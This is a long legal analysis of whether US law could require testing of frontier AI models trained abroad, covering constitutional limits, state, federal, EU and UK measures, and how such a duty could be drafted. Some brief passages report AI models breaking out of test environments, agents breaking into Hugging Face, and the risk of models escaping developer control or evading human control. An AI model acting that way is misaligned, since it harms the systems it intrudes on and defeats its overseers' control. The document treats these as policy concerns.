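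The closest precedents concern encryption software in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed an export license to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, treating the code as speech and the license requirement as an unlawful restraint on publication. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected speech but called for intermediate scrutiny, because code also makes computers do things.

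Both men wanted to show their code to other people, but the developer in the example run wants to execute its code on 100,000 chips, which by itself communicates nothing. A court could treat a rule about running the code as a regulation of conduct and uphold it easily. The developer would answer that training determines what a model will later write, and that its own choices of data and goals resemble an editor's.

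No appeals court appears to have settled whether training is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the output of Character.AI's chatbot was protected speech. Peter Salib argued in 2024 that AI outputs are not protected speech, while Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that they generally are, partly because users have a right to receive information.

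Even if training is speech, a rule based on computing power seems more likely to face intermediate scrutiny than strict scrutiny, because a threshold of 10^26 operations applies regardless of what the training data contains. In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court assumed that forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because the government's concern about foreign access to Americans' data was unrelated to the content of the videos, and it upheld the law.

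A lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, like the one in the outbound investment rule, would be harder to defend because it depends on the subject of the data. The government might say its concern is what the model can do, not any idea. But as Furman explains, courts can treat a restriction on speech as content-based if it depends on the speech's "function or purpose". The safer argument would be that training a model on DNA sequences is not speech.

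### Publishing research and advising a foreign team

Publishing a paper on training methods is ordinary speech, so a law requiring a license to publish one would probably be unconstitutional. A law regulating AI training should therefore exempt published research, as the nuclear licensing rules do.

Advice to a particular foreign team falls between publishing and training. The leading case is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). American activists wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which the United States lists as a terrorist organization, how to use international law and petition the United Nations. A federal law banned expert help to such groups. The Supreme Court treated the ban as a restriction on speech because it covered advice based on specialized knowledge but not general knowledge. The Court applied a demanding standard of review but upheld the law by six votes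 to three. Congress had found that all contributions to these groups further terrorism, and the Court accepted executive branch evidence on the same point.

The government has had less success in court defending similar restrictions on help to the International Criminal Court, which prosecutes war crimes and other atrocities. In February 2025 President Trump used IEEPA to sanction the court's prosecutor, partly over arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The order forbade Americans to provide services for the prosecutor's benefit. Matthew Smith, an American who had supplied evidence of atrocities in Myanmar, stopped doing so for fear of punishment.

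In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), a federal judge in Maine provisionally blocked the government from enforcing the order against Smith and another advocate. She found that the order would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny because it banned help on investigations that had nothing to do with the United States or its allies. She contrasted it with earlier IEEPA orders that courts had upheld because they narrowly targeted money going to terrorist groups.

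Twelve days later Furman applied strict scrutiny and permanently barred the government from enforcing the order against the two law professors who had sued. He noted that the order covered help with cases in Ukraine and Sudan, which the United States had supported. The decision protected no one else. After the United States announced sanctions on the ICC itself in October 2026, a judge permanently barred penalties on groups that work with it, as Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC*. The judge was again Furman, and the ruling covered two US-based human rights organizations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge bars sanctions on human rights orgs for working with ICC*.

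These rulings cast doubt on the facilitation bans described earlier. A ban on an American engineer's comments on the foreign team's code during an untested stage would probably face strict scrutiny, because the comments would pass on specialized skill. Congress could improve its chances by banning only advice that helps continue an untested run above the threshold, and allowing it again once the tests were done. It should also make findings, supported by evidence, about why such advice is dangerous. Even then, the government would be relying on a case about terrorist groups to restrict conversations within an otherwise lawful company.

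The foreign engineers would have a weaker claim. In May 2026 a federal judge blocked sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an Italian human rights expert at the United Nations who lives in Tunisia and had urged the International Criminal Court to prosecute Israeli officials. In June the D.C. Circuit appeals court put most of that ruling on hold (*Cali v. Trump*, 2026). Two of the three judges reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect foreigners' speech abroad. They relied partly on a 2020 Supreme Court decision that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The organizations in that case were affiliates of American groups.

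The appeals court's order is temporary and the case continues. If its reasoning holds, the 15 foreign engineers and the subsidiary could not claim free speech protection for their work in the host country, but the American engineers, the managers and the Delaware developer could. The foreign engineers would gain that protection while visiting California. The lack of a speech defense does not give the United States jurisdiction over the foreign engineers or the subsidiary.

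### Passports and travel

In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the right to travel abroad is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment, and that Congress had not authorized officials to deny passports because of people's beliefs. The State Department had refused the artist Rockwell Kent a passport because of his alleged Communist ties. In 1964, the Court struck down a statute that denied passports to members of Communist organizations, because it applied regardless of what they knew or why they were traveling.

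Later cases allowed the government to restrict travel more. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on using US passports to visit Cuba, which applied regardless of travelers' opinions. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981) it let the State Department revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American intelligence agents abroad. In *Regan v. Wald* (1984) it upheld, by five votes to four, a Treasury rule that stopped most tourism to Cuba by restricting what Americans could spend there.

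These decisions suggest that the government could act against one engineer if it had evidence that she was about to cause serious harm, or restrict travel to one hostile country for reasons of foreign policy. They offer much less support for requiring every AI researcher to get permission before leaving the country, since most would be going to conferences or on vacation. IEEPA would not authorize such a requirement, because the act exempts transactions ordinarily incident to travel, such as buying a plane ticket.

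A training duty could regulate US persons' work at a data center abroad without controlling their travel. If the law required tests before each stage, the 25 US-person engineers in the example run could fly to the host country freely, but could not continue the run without the tests.

### Fair notice of what the law forbids

Under the Fifth Amendment, a criminal law must be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. The law professors in the International Criminal Court sanctions case argued that "services by, to, or for the benefit of" a sanctioned person was too vague. Furman did not need to decide the point, but noted that the government had not defined the phrase. The activists in the 2010 terrorism case lost a similar argument because the law clearly covered the help they wanted to give.

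An engineer could raise this objection if a training law punished her for "supporting" a run that had not been "adequately" tested. She might have fixed a bug in software that many teams use, or reasonably believed that the tests were good enough. A compute threshold with clear counting rules would give better notice. Congress could also punish individuals only for knowing violations and leave disputes about the quality of tests to civil cases against the developer.

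Letting people ask officials for guidance would help with hard cases, but they should not have to ask before ordinary conversations. The government had given Albanese's family a license for dealings connected with her role as a parent. In the opinion attached to Smith and Radhakrishnan's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), the district judge held that having to rely on such a license was itself an injury to Albanese's American daughter, who "should not have to retain a lawyer" to buy her mother a gift. An engineer who needed a license before answering a colleague's question could make a similar complaint.

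The Fifth Amendment also limits US courts' power over foreign defendants, though less than many lawyers had assumed. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets American victims of terrorism abroad sue Palestinian organizations in the United States. A similar clause could help the government sue the subsidiary in an American court, but it would need to be as narrow as the one in *Fuld* and rest on as clear a link to the United States.

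### The best case for each side

A developer challenging a testing duty would probably rely on *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), in which the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used. The developer would argue that an AI model needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink, so limiting computing power limits what the developer can express. It could add that the government may not decide which models are safe enough to exist, just as it may not decide which books are.

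The government would reply that the duty resembles a fire code for a printing plant. It applies to everyone above the threshold, and a developer that passes the tests may train a model to express any views. The government would also stress that Congress had authorized the rule and that national security was at stake, although the Supreme Court has said that security concerns do not remove the need for judicial review.

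The government has the better argument as long as the tests measure dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a pathogen or evading human control. It would lose much of that advantage if a model could fail for expressing the wrong political opinions, because the duty would then depend on content. The government could probably also require developers to report how much computing they used and which tests they ran, but requiring them to publish their views on contested subjects would be riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism.

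| Part of a training duty | Main legal issue | Outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before each stage of a commercial run, binding US persons | Whether the text clearly applies abroad | Fairly safe |
| Parent's duty to make its subsidiary test | How much control the parent has | Fairly safe |
| Reports on computing, staff and test results | Whether reports stay factual | Fairly safe |
| The same tests for unpaid academic work abroad | Foreign commerce power | Uncertain |
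| Presidential order under IEEPA | Foreign threat, major questions doctrine | Uncertain, and weaker the broader it is |
| Ban on advising a foreign team during an untested stage | Strict scrutiny | Exposed unless narrow and backed by evidence |
| License to publish training research | Restraint on publication | Very exposed |
| Permission for AI researchers to travel | Right to travel | Very exposed |

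## How AI laws and bills treat training abroad

Congress could probably require American developers to test the models they train abroad, but few AI laws or bills mention where training happens. Most apply to a developer because its model is very large or because it sells the model in a particular market. Whether they would cover the example run depends on the wording of their definitions, and sometimes on what the developer does with the finished model.

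### State laws and the EU AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced AI models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, a Washington think tank. A safety framework is a company's own plan for assessing and limiting the serious risks of its models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10^26 operations. The definition does not depend on where the computers are. The example run is ten times the threshold, and the managers in California start it, so the Delaware developer would be covered even though its subsidiary does the training.

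A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, so the law covers models that the developer never sells. The developer could argue that the law should not apply to work abroad, since California courts also presume that state statutes apply only within the state. The state would reply that the developer writes its framework and reports at its California headquarters.

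Even if the state won, SB 53 would not let it control the training run. The law does not require particular tests between stages, and its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2 percent of the run's estimated computing cost.

New York's RAISE Act depended more on a local connection. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would have covered a model that the Delaware developer trained abroad and sold to New Yorkers, but not one that the developer kept for research at sites outside New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

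The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, and must evaluate the model and reduce its risks.

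These duties can reach training abroad, since one recital in the Act's explanatory preamble says providers should have a copyright policy that meets EU standards wherever the training took place. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Another recital excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights in the EU. A French developer could train a model in Abu Dhabi for its own research and have no duties under these provisions. The same would be true if it trained the model in Paris, so the Act gives it no reason to move the run abroad.

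### Federal bills based on commerce

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's phrase about training or initiating training and the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It adds the conditions that the developer operate "in interstate or foreign commerce" and that someone make the model available or use it in such commerce.

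The definitions do not mention where training takes place. In the Aramco case, similar wording did not make Title VII apply overseas. The government would have a better argument here, because the main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers each of the developer's frontier models. The Delaware developer would do much of that work in California, so a court could treat the duty as domestic even when the framework covers a model in another country.

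The outcome is less certain for a model that the developer never sells. Under the July text, a framework must cover the decision about whether to use a model internally, so the sponsors clearly had unreleased models in mind. If staff in California used the offshore model, the government could argue that the developer was using it in foreign commerce. That argument would be much weaker if only the subsidiary used the model, entirely within the host country.

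The strictest duties depend on the developer's size. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Developers in a higher tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from the Office of Lori Trahan (2026). Computing for the example run would cost about $557 million, so two runs of that size would meet the spending test for the "large" tier.

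The July text counts the spending of a developer's affiliates toward the developer's total, but it defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. A lawyer could argue that a subsidiary the developer owns directly is not an affiliate, so the money it spends on its own lease doesn't count. A court might reject such an odd result, but Congress could prevent the argument by adding the word "directly".

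The duties fall on companies, so neither the 22 American engineers nor their 15 foreign colleagues would have any. According to the LessWrong post *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model, even one it uses only internally. Commerce could serve such an order on the Delaware parent, which could then shut down the subsidiary's access to the model.

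Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals as well. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced one of them, the MONITOR Act, on December 3, 2026, Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The requirement would also apply to models trained abroad and released in the United States, but it would do little during the 116 days of training because it begins at release.

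The other proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would do more to control development. Its sponsors published an outline in November, and the discussion draft that followed would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, according to Hashim and colleagues. A limit on capability growth would give developers more reason to move abroad than a publication rule would. The sponsors' announcement, Office of Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), refers to "frontier labs" but does not define which companies or places the act would cover. The evaluators would need the host government's consent to work at an offshore data center.

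The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would restrict AI development the most. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to the magazine Reason. A developer might accept a six-week test at home, but an indefinite pause would give it a strong reason to continue development abroad. The ban's effect would therefore depend largely on whether it covered foreign sites.

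An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden, for three years, state laws specifically about AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would probably have suspended parts of SB 53, including its duties concerning models used internally. The three current proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. If Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

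### Hawley's ban on research with China

On January 29, 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley proposed the clearest person-based control on AI work, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (S. 321). It would forbid US persons to intentionally conduct AI research or development in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. Elsewhere, it would forbid them to do such work for, or in collaboration with, a Chinese "entity of concern", which includes the Chinese government and every Chinese university, research laboratory and company, with no exception for civilian work.

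Unlike the Commerce Department's May 2025 statement, S. 321 would prohibit an American in Singapore from helping a Hangzhou company train a shopping assistant. The bill has no compute threshold and defines AI to include any software that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", so an American professor who developed a crop-forecasting program with a colleague at a Chinese university could violate it. The bill would also restrict the transfer of research information, raising the free speech problems that courts found in the International Criminal Court sanctions.

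The bill's definition of a US person includes people and companies that a listed American controls, so the bill would bind a foreign subsidiary directly. The bill defines "control" using the test that the US government applies when it reviews foreign investments in American companies. That test depends on who has the power to decide important matters and sets no minimum ownership percentage, so an equally owned joint venture could be covered.

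The drafting is less careful about individuals. The phrase "wherever located or employed" appears only in a clause about permanent residents with protected status. Citizens are covered by a definition borrowed from a 1992 law on Cuba. An American citizen working for a Chinese company in Dubai could argue that Congress included the phrase for permanent residents but not for citizens. The argument would probably fail, because a ban on research inside China plainly applies to conduct abroad, but applying the phrase to everyone would prevent it.

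A company that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and would lose its federal contracts and licenses, and an individual could be fined up to $1 million. Violators could not receive federal financial assistance for five years, and the government could ask a court to stop the work. For a company in the middle of a training run, a court order might matter more than the fine.

S. 321 would bar the Delaware developer from moving the example run to Shanghai, even to train its own model with its own staff. It would restrict the run in a friendly host country only if a Chinese entity took part. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee.

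### A British bill that stops at the border

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote as an act of the UK Parliament, takes the opposite approach to foreign conduct. It would ban developing AI capable of defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. It would also ban work toward automating AI research. Individuals could be imprisoned for life, and companies could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

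Clause 38 limits these offenses to activities carried out in the United Kingdom and exempts those "wholly outside" it. A British engineer could therefore work on a banned system in Abu Dhabi without committing an offense, but the Chemical Weapons Act would apply if the same engineer helped with a chemical weapon there.

Projects split between countries are harder cases. An activity counts as taking place in the United Kingdom if a "substantial part" of its technical, computational, operational or organizational steps happens there. Suppose the developer in the example run were British, its six managers worked in London, and the model fell under the ban. Prosecutors could argue that the approvals were organizational steps that all took place in London. The developer would reply that a court should consider all the steps together, and that the computation and most of the engineering happened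 abroad. The word "or" supports the prosecutors' reading, but the text does not settle the question.

Clause 38 also covers anyone who "directs, controls or materially influences" an activity, but only if the activity is "in the United Kingdom". Courts may consider who approved, funded or staffed it. This provision would mainly catch people such as a manager in New York who directed a project in Manchester. It would not by itself catch a manager in London who directed a project in Abu Dhabi, because the project would first have to meet the substantial-part test. If the developer moved its managers abroad too, the whole project would be exempt, even if everyone on it were British.

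If the run did count as British, Clause 22 could also make foreign engineers at the data center liable. It treats anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offense as having committed that offense, whatever their nationality. The engineers would argue, however, that they did all their own work outside the United Kingdom.

ControlAI's bill would require the government to plan for the possibility that activity in another country produces a superintelligent system, and to report each year on attempts to evade controls across borders. But it would rely mainly on diplomacy, by requiring the government to seek a worldwide ban.

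### What a treaty could require of each country

The bill lists what that agreement should include: a ban by all parties, controls on computing power and dangerous capabilities, inspections, a way for other countries to join, and measures to encourage them to join. The list does not include a duty for countries to punish their own nationals for what they do abroad.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to extend its criminal law to banned activities that its nationals undertake anywhere. The British offense for nationals abroad helps fulfill that requirement. A similar article in an AI treaty would matter most in a country that had not joined. The treaty's inspectors would have no right to enter a data center there, but the French, British and American engineers inside could face prosecution at home.

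An agreement would also cause less resentment than the pipeline sanctions did, because each government would bind its own people under terms that the others had accepted. But engineers from countries that stayed out would still be free to work on the training run, and a developer could recruit them.

### Rules for selling and rules for people

Most of these laws and bills depend at least partly on where a developer sells its model. A pure market-access rule sets conditions for selling a product that apply to every seller, whatever its nationality. Hawley has also proposed a rule of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal in 2025. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce until the system met safety criteria. The Energy Department would run the testing program, which would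 include attempts to find the model's weaknesses and third-party evaluations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

The two approaches cover different developers at different times:

| Case | Market-access rule | Person-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| US developer trains abroad and sells in the United States | Applies by the time of sale | Can apply during training |
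| US developer trains abroad and never sells the model | Misses it | Can apply during training |
| Foreign developer without US staff trains abroad and sells in the United States | Applies by the time of sale | Misses it |
| Foreign developer without US staff trains abroad and sells elsewhere | Misses it | Misses it |

A market-access rule treats competitors equally, whereas a person-based training rule would invite the complaint American companies made about the bribery law, that it put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. A market-access rule is also easier to enforce against a foreign company, because the government can block its sales without arresting anyone or visiting its data center.

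Such a rule can also influence training. If a government approved only models that had passed tests at each stage, a developer would have to run those tests from the beginning and keep the records. A developer that skipped them could not make up for it by testing the finished model.

That threat works only if the developer wants the market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation, mainly over data protection. Few American developers could afford to give up the US market, but a smaller country would have much less leverage.

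Market-access rules are weakest against dangers that arise before a model is sold. A thief could copy a model from an offshore data center, or the model could escape its developer's control, months before anyone applied to sell it. Jacobs made a related complaint when announcing the SAFE AI outline, saying that companies' models were already breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies.

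A developer could also use an offshore model it never sells to help build a smaller one that passes every test, then sell only the smaller model. Regulators would see only that model unless they asked how the developer had made it.

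## What a duty on training abroad would have to contain

Market-access rules can leave a model untested until its developer wants to sell it. A law that covered the months of training would have to bind the companies and people who do the work. Congress could build one from laws that already follow Americans abroad. A short version might have four clauses:

- A covered developer may not start or continue a stage of training a covered model, in any country, until the model has passed the tests that US law requires at home.
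- The developer is liable if a company it controls carries out an untested stage, or if anyone else does so with its code, checkpoints or money.
- A US person with authority over a foreign company's training run may not order or approve an untested stage.
- The developer must notify the government at least 30 days before a run abroad begins.

The draft has to define "covered", and it assumes that a domestic testing rule exists. Congress has not passed one.

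### Companies first, then individuals

The company should carry the main duty. The Delaware developer in the example run has money, records and customers in the United States, and it can order a test, which most engineers can't do.

A duty on individuals matters when no American company is in charge, for instance when an American chief scientist runs an Emirati laboratory. It also has more drawbacks than a duty on companies. Each person would have to judge whether a stage had passed the tests, and a broad ban on helping foreign colleagues would raise constitutional doubts. Congress could therefore apply the duty only to individuals who order or approve a stage, and separately forbid ordinary engineers to falsify test records.

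### Why compute alone is a weak trigger

California's SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that set new performance records. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

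Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he added that relying on it had already left one incident outside regulation, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

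The table shows what these numbers mean on chips like those in the example run, at $2 per chip-hour.

| Operations | Time on 100,000 chips | Time on 10,000 chips | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 116 days | 3.2 years | $557 million |
| 10^26 | 12 days | 116 days | $56 million |
| 10^25 | 28 hours | 12 days | $5.6 million |

A developer could avoid a 10^26-operation threshold without going abroad by training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, which it could do in about ten days.

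Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover that run, but also much smaller companies. The investor David Sacks complained in October that a draft bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10^25, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

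Any fixed threshold will also go out of date. The July FRONTIER text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets the regulator raise the threshold, partly to reflect more efficient algorithms, but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computing, the regulator would need to lower the threshold.

Compute still has the advantage that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before a run begins. The Anthropic disclosure also covers most of its models, but not all. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest runs, a compute threshold would still cover those runs.

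### Capability and spending tests

A law could instead apply to models that can do dangerous things. This is closer to what worries legislators, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a developer might learn that it needed permission for a stage of training only after finishing it.

Researchers have looked for an earlier signal, and one candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first phase of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that developers agree on limits based on loss and other measurements. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns by trial and feedback.

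That phase can make a large difference. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but a lower score, 137 against 149. Radar Digital notes that the companies measured loss on different data and that the capability scores came from different test settings, so comparisons between companies are rough. The three Sonnet models are better evidence because one company built them all.

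Developers could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter "Z". It would predict ordinary text worse than its abilities suggest and so stay within the limit.

A third option is to apply the duty to developers based on how much they spend. A 2025 text of New York's RAISE bill, published by the New York State Senate, covers a developer that has spent more than $5 million on computing for one advanced model and more than $100 million on training such models in total. At $2 per chip-hour, $5 million buys about 9 × 10^24 operations, which is close to Anthropic's proposed threshold. The $100 million requirement excludes most start-ups, which addresses part of Sacks's objection.

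Spending changes quickly too. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The FRONTIER Act's top tier requires $10 billion of spending over three years, an amount Anthropic nearly reached in that one quarter. A spending test could also miss a developer abroad if the host government gave it free computing, so the law should count the market price of the computing, whoever pays for it.

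None of these tests works well alone, but Congress could combine them. It could use spending to identify the developers, then apply the duty to any of their runs above 10^25 operations. The duty would also cover a smaller run if the developer expected the model to match one that had already needed testing. The evidence would be the forecasts the developer needs to plan the run anyway.

### Training split between sites and companies

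A developer could pretrain a model in one country, finish it in another, and argue that each site stayed below the threshold. The July FRONTIER text addresses part of this problem by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of the original run. But it refers to changes that "the developer applies", which may not cover work done by a subsidiary or partner. A law on offshore training should count all the computing that went into the model, regardless of who did it or where.

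In distillation, a developer trains a large model, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with similar abilities. This is harder to count because the smaller run may use very little computing. Legislators could borrow the New York text's definition of distillation and treat a distilled model as covered if the larger one was.

The law would also need to stop developers from relabeling training as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same problem in proposals to limit the computing that companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather include too much than too little, and would ignore work that uses hardly any computing. Their simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. That definition would be too broad for a testing duty, because it would restrict the safety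 work and evaluations the law is meant to encourage. Their preference for including too much does suit doubtful cases, however.

### Notice, permission or the same conditions

Notice is the lightest requirement. It tells officials where a run is happening and who is responsible, provided that it comes before the run.

A licensing rule would let officials refuse a training run or set conditions on it, but nuclear licensing takes about nine months on average. The MONITOR Act would require a license to release a model, and a delay there would cost the developer sales. If a training run were delayed, a developer renting 100,000 chips would pay about $4.8 million a day for them to sit idle, unless it found other work for them.

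The third choice is to apply the domestic rule abroad without adding a separate permit. The SAFE AI Act draft shows what the rule might include. According to Hashim and colleagues, a federal office could limit capability growth and "inputs to the development of frontier models" and require set levels of human oversight. If those requirements applied equally in California and Abu Dhabi, a developer could not avoid them by moving its training.

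This approach depends entirely on the domestic law. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so extending it abroad would require little more than publication and audits. But imposing stricter rules abroad than at home would look like protectionism to host governments.

A combination of notice and licensing seems best. The duty would impose the same conditions everywhere and require advance notice of every large training run abroad, but it would require a license only where the host government might seize the model or block the tests.

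### Knowledge, control and recusal

The developer should be liable if it had reason to know that a stage was untested, since it designs the run. Individuals need more protection, because an engineer who maintains one part of the software may not know whether last week's evaluation was adequate.

BIS (2025) combined its warning about AI training with guidance on red flags and a rule that exporters may not "self-blind", or avoid learning facts that would trigger a duty. A training law could do the same, with red flags such as a missing approval record, a run that changes its name halfway through, or a sudden order to keep American staff out of meetings. The developer could also give everyone on the run a signed statement that each stage had passed. This would protect engineers who relied on it in good faith and make it easy to prosecute a manager who signed a false one.

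The duty would also have to define control. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who drafted a federal AI statute, would treat a company as an affiliate if another holds 25 percent of its votes, can appoint most of its board or otherwise has a controlling influence over it. That would cover the equally owned joint ventures that the outbound investment rule misses. But four developers could each own a quarter of one laboratory, and perhaps none of them could order a test. The draft duty therefore also covers whoever supplies the code, checkpoints or money, since a supplier can withhold them until the tests are done.

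Recusal should be available only to Americans at companies that no US person controls or supplies, and Americans who recuse themselves should have to notify the government.

### Research and approved countries

The New York text exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. A developer could exploit a similar exemption by paying a foreign university to train its model. The exemption should end when a covered developer provides most of the money or receives exclusive rights to the result. Publishing research, responding to emergencies and testing a model for safety should always be exempt.

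Approved host countries could run the tests themselves, and the United States would accept the results. The list of approved countries would need regular review, because a country could weaken its rules after joining. The COINS Act is a useful precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service, it instructs the executive branch to encourage other countries to adopt similar controls.

### Penalties that exceed the savings

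The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow civil fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Over 116 days, fines for one continuing violation could reach $116 million, about a fifth of the example developer's computing cost. Some developers might pay that to finish first. A fine based on worldwide revenue, or on a multiple of the computing cost, would be harder to absorb.

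The bill's emergency orders carry stronger penalties: criminal liability for willful violations and fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, which could total $1.16 billion over the whole run. These orders can suspend development itself, but only if the Commerce Secretary determines that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days, just long enough for the six weeks of tests in the example. A skipped test would not by itself justify such an order, so the ordinary fines matter more.

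A fine would also leave the developer with an untested model. The Treasury can force investors to sell an illegal stake, and a training law could similarly let a court order a developer to seal or delete a checkpoint. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission used consumer law to require Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete models it had developed with its users' pictures. Deletion would be less reliable at an offshore site, because someone there could have kept a copy.

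### Three designs for the example run

Suppose the developer skips the tests and the subsidiary starts the next stage. Congress could have written the duty in three ways.

| In the example run | Engineers only | Company and subsidiaries | Company plus a ban on directing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware developer | No duty | Liable for its own acts and its subsidiary's | Liable for its own acts |
| Subsidiary | No duty | Its parent pays for violations | No duty |
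| 25 US-person engineers | May not work on the stage | No personal duty | May not order or approve the stage |
| 15 other engineers | No duty | No personal duty, but their work can make the developer liable | No duty |
| 6 managers in California | No duty | No personal duty, but their approval makes the developer liable | May not approve the stage |
| What remains lawful | The 15 finish the stage with the developer's code and money | Americans direct an untested run for an independent foreign company | A foreign manager at the subsidiary approves the stage, and the 25 keep working on it |

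The engineers-only design is the weakest, since it punishes staff and leaves the people who decided to skip the tests alone.

The company-and-subsidiaries design fits the example best because the developer can't escape it by changing who does the work or who signs the approval. It doesn't cover Americans who work for a company that no American developer controls. A ban on directing fills part of that gap, but a developer subject only to that ban could promote one of the 15 foreigners and let him approve everything. The draft duty therefore combines the two designs.

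### Giving up citizenship

An American who renounces her citizenship is free of duties based on it, but renouncing does not excuse earlier violations. She normally has to renounce in person before a US diplomat or consular officer abroad, and she will be stateless if she has no other nationality. Permanent residents can give up their status more easily.

The United States imposes an exit tax on some citizens who leave, and on some people who leave after holding permanent residence in at least eight of the previous 15 years. They owe it if their net worth is at least $2 million, if their average federal income tax bill over the past five years was above a limit ($211,000 a year in 2026), or if they fail to certify that they paid their taxes properly. An unmarried engineer earning about $700,000 a year would exceed the income tax limit.

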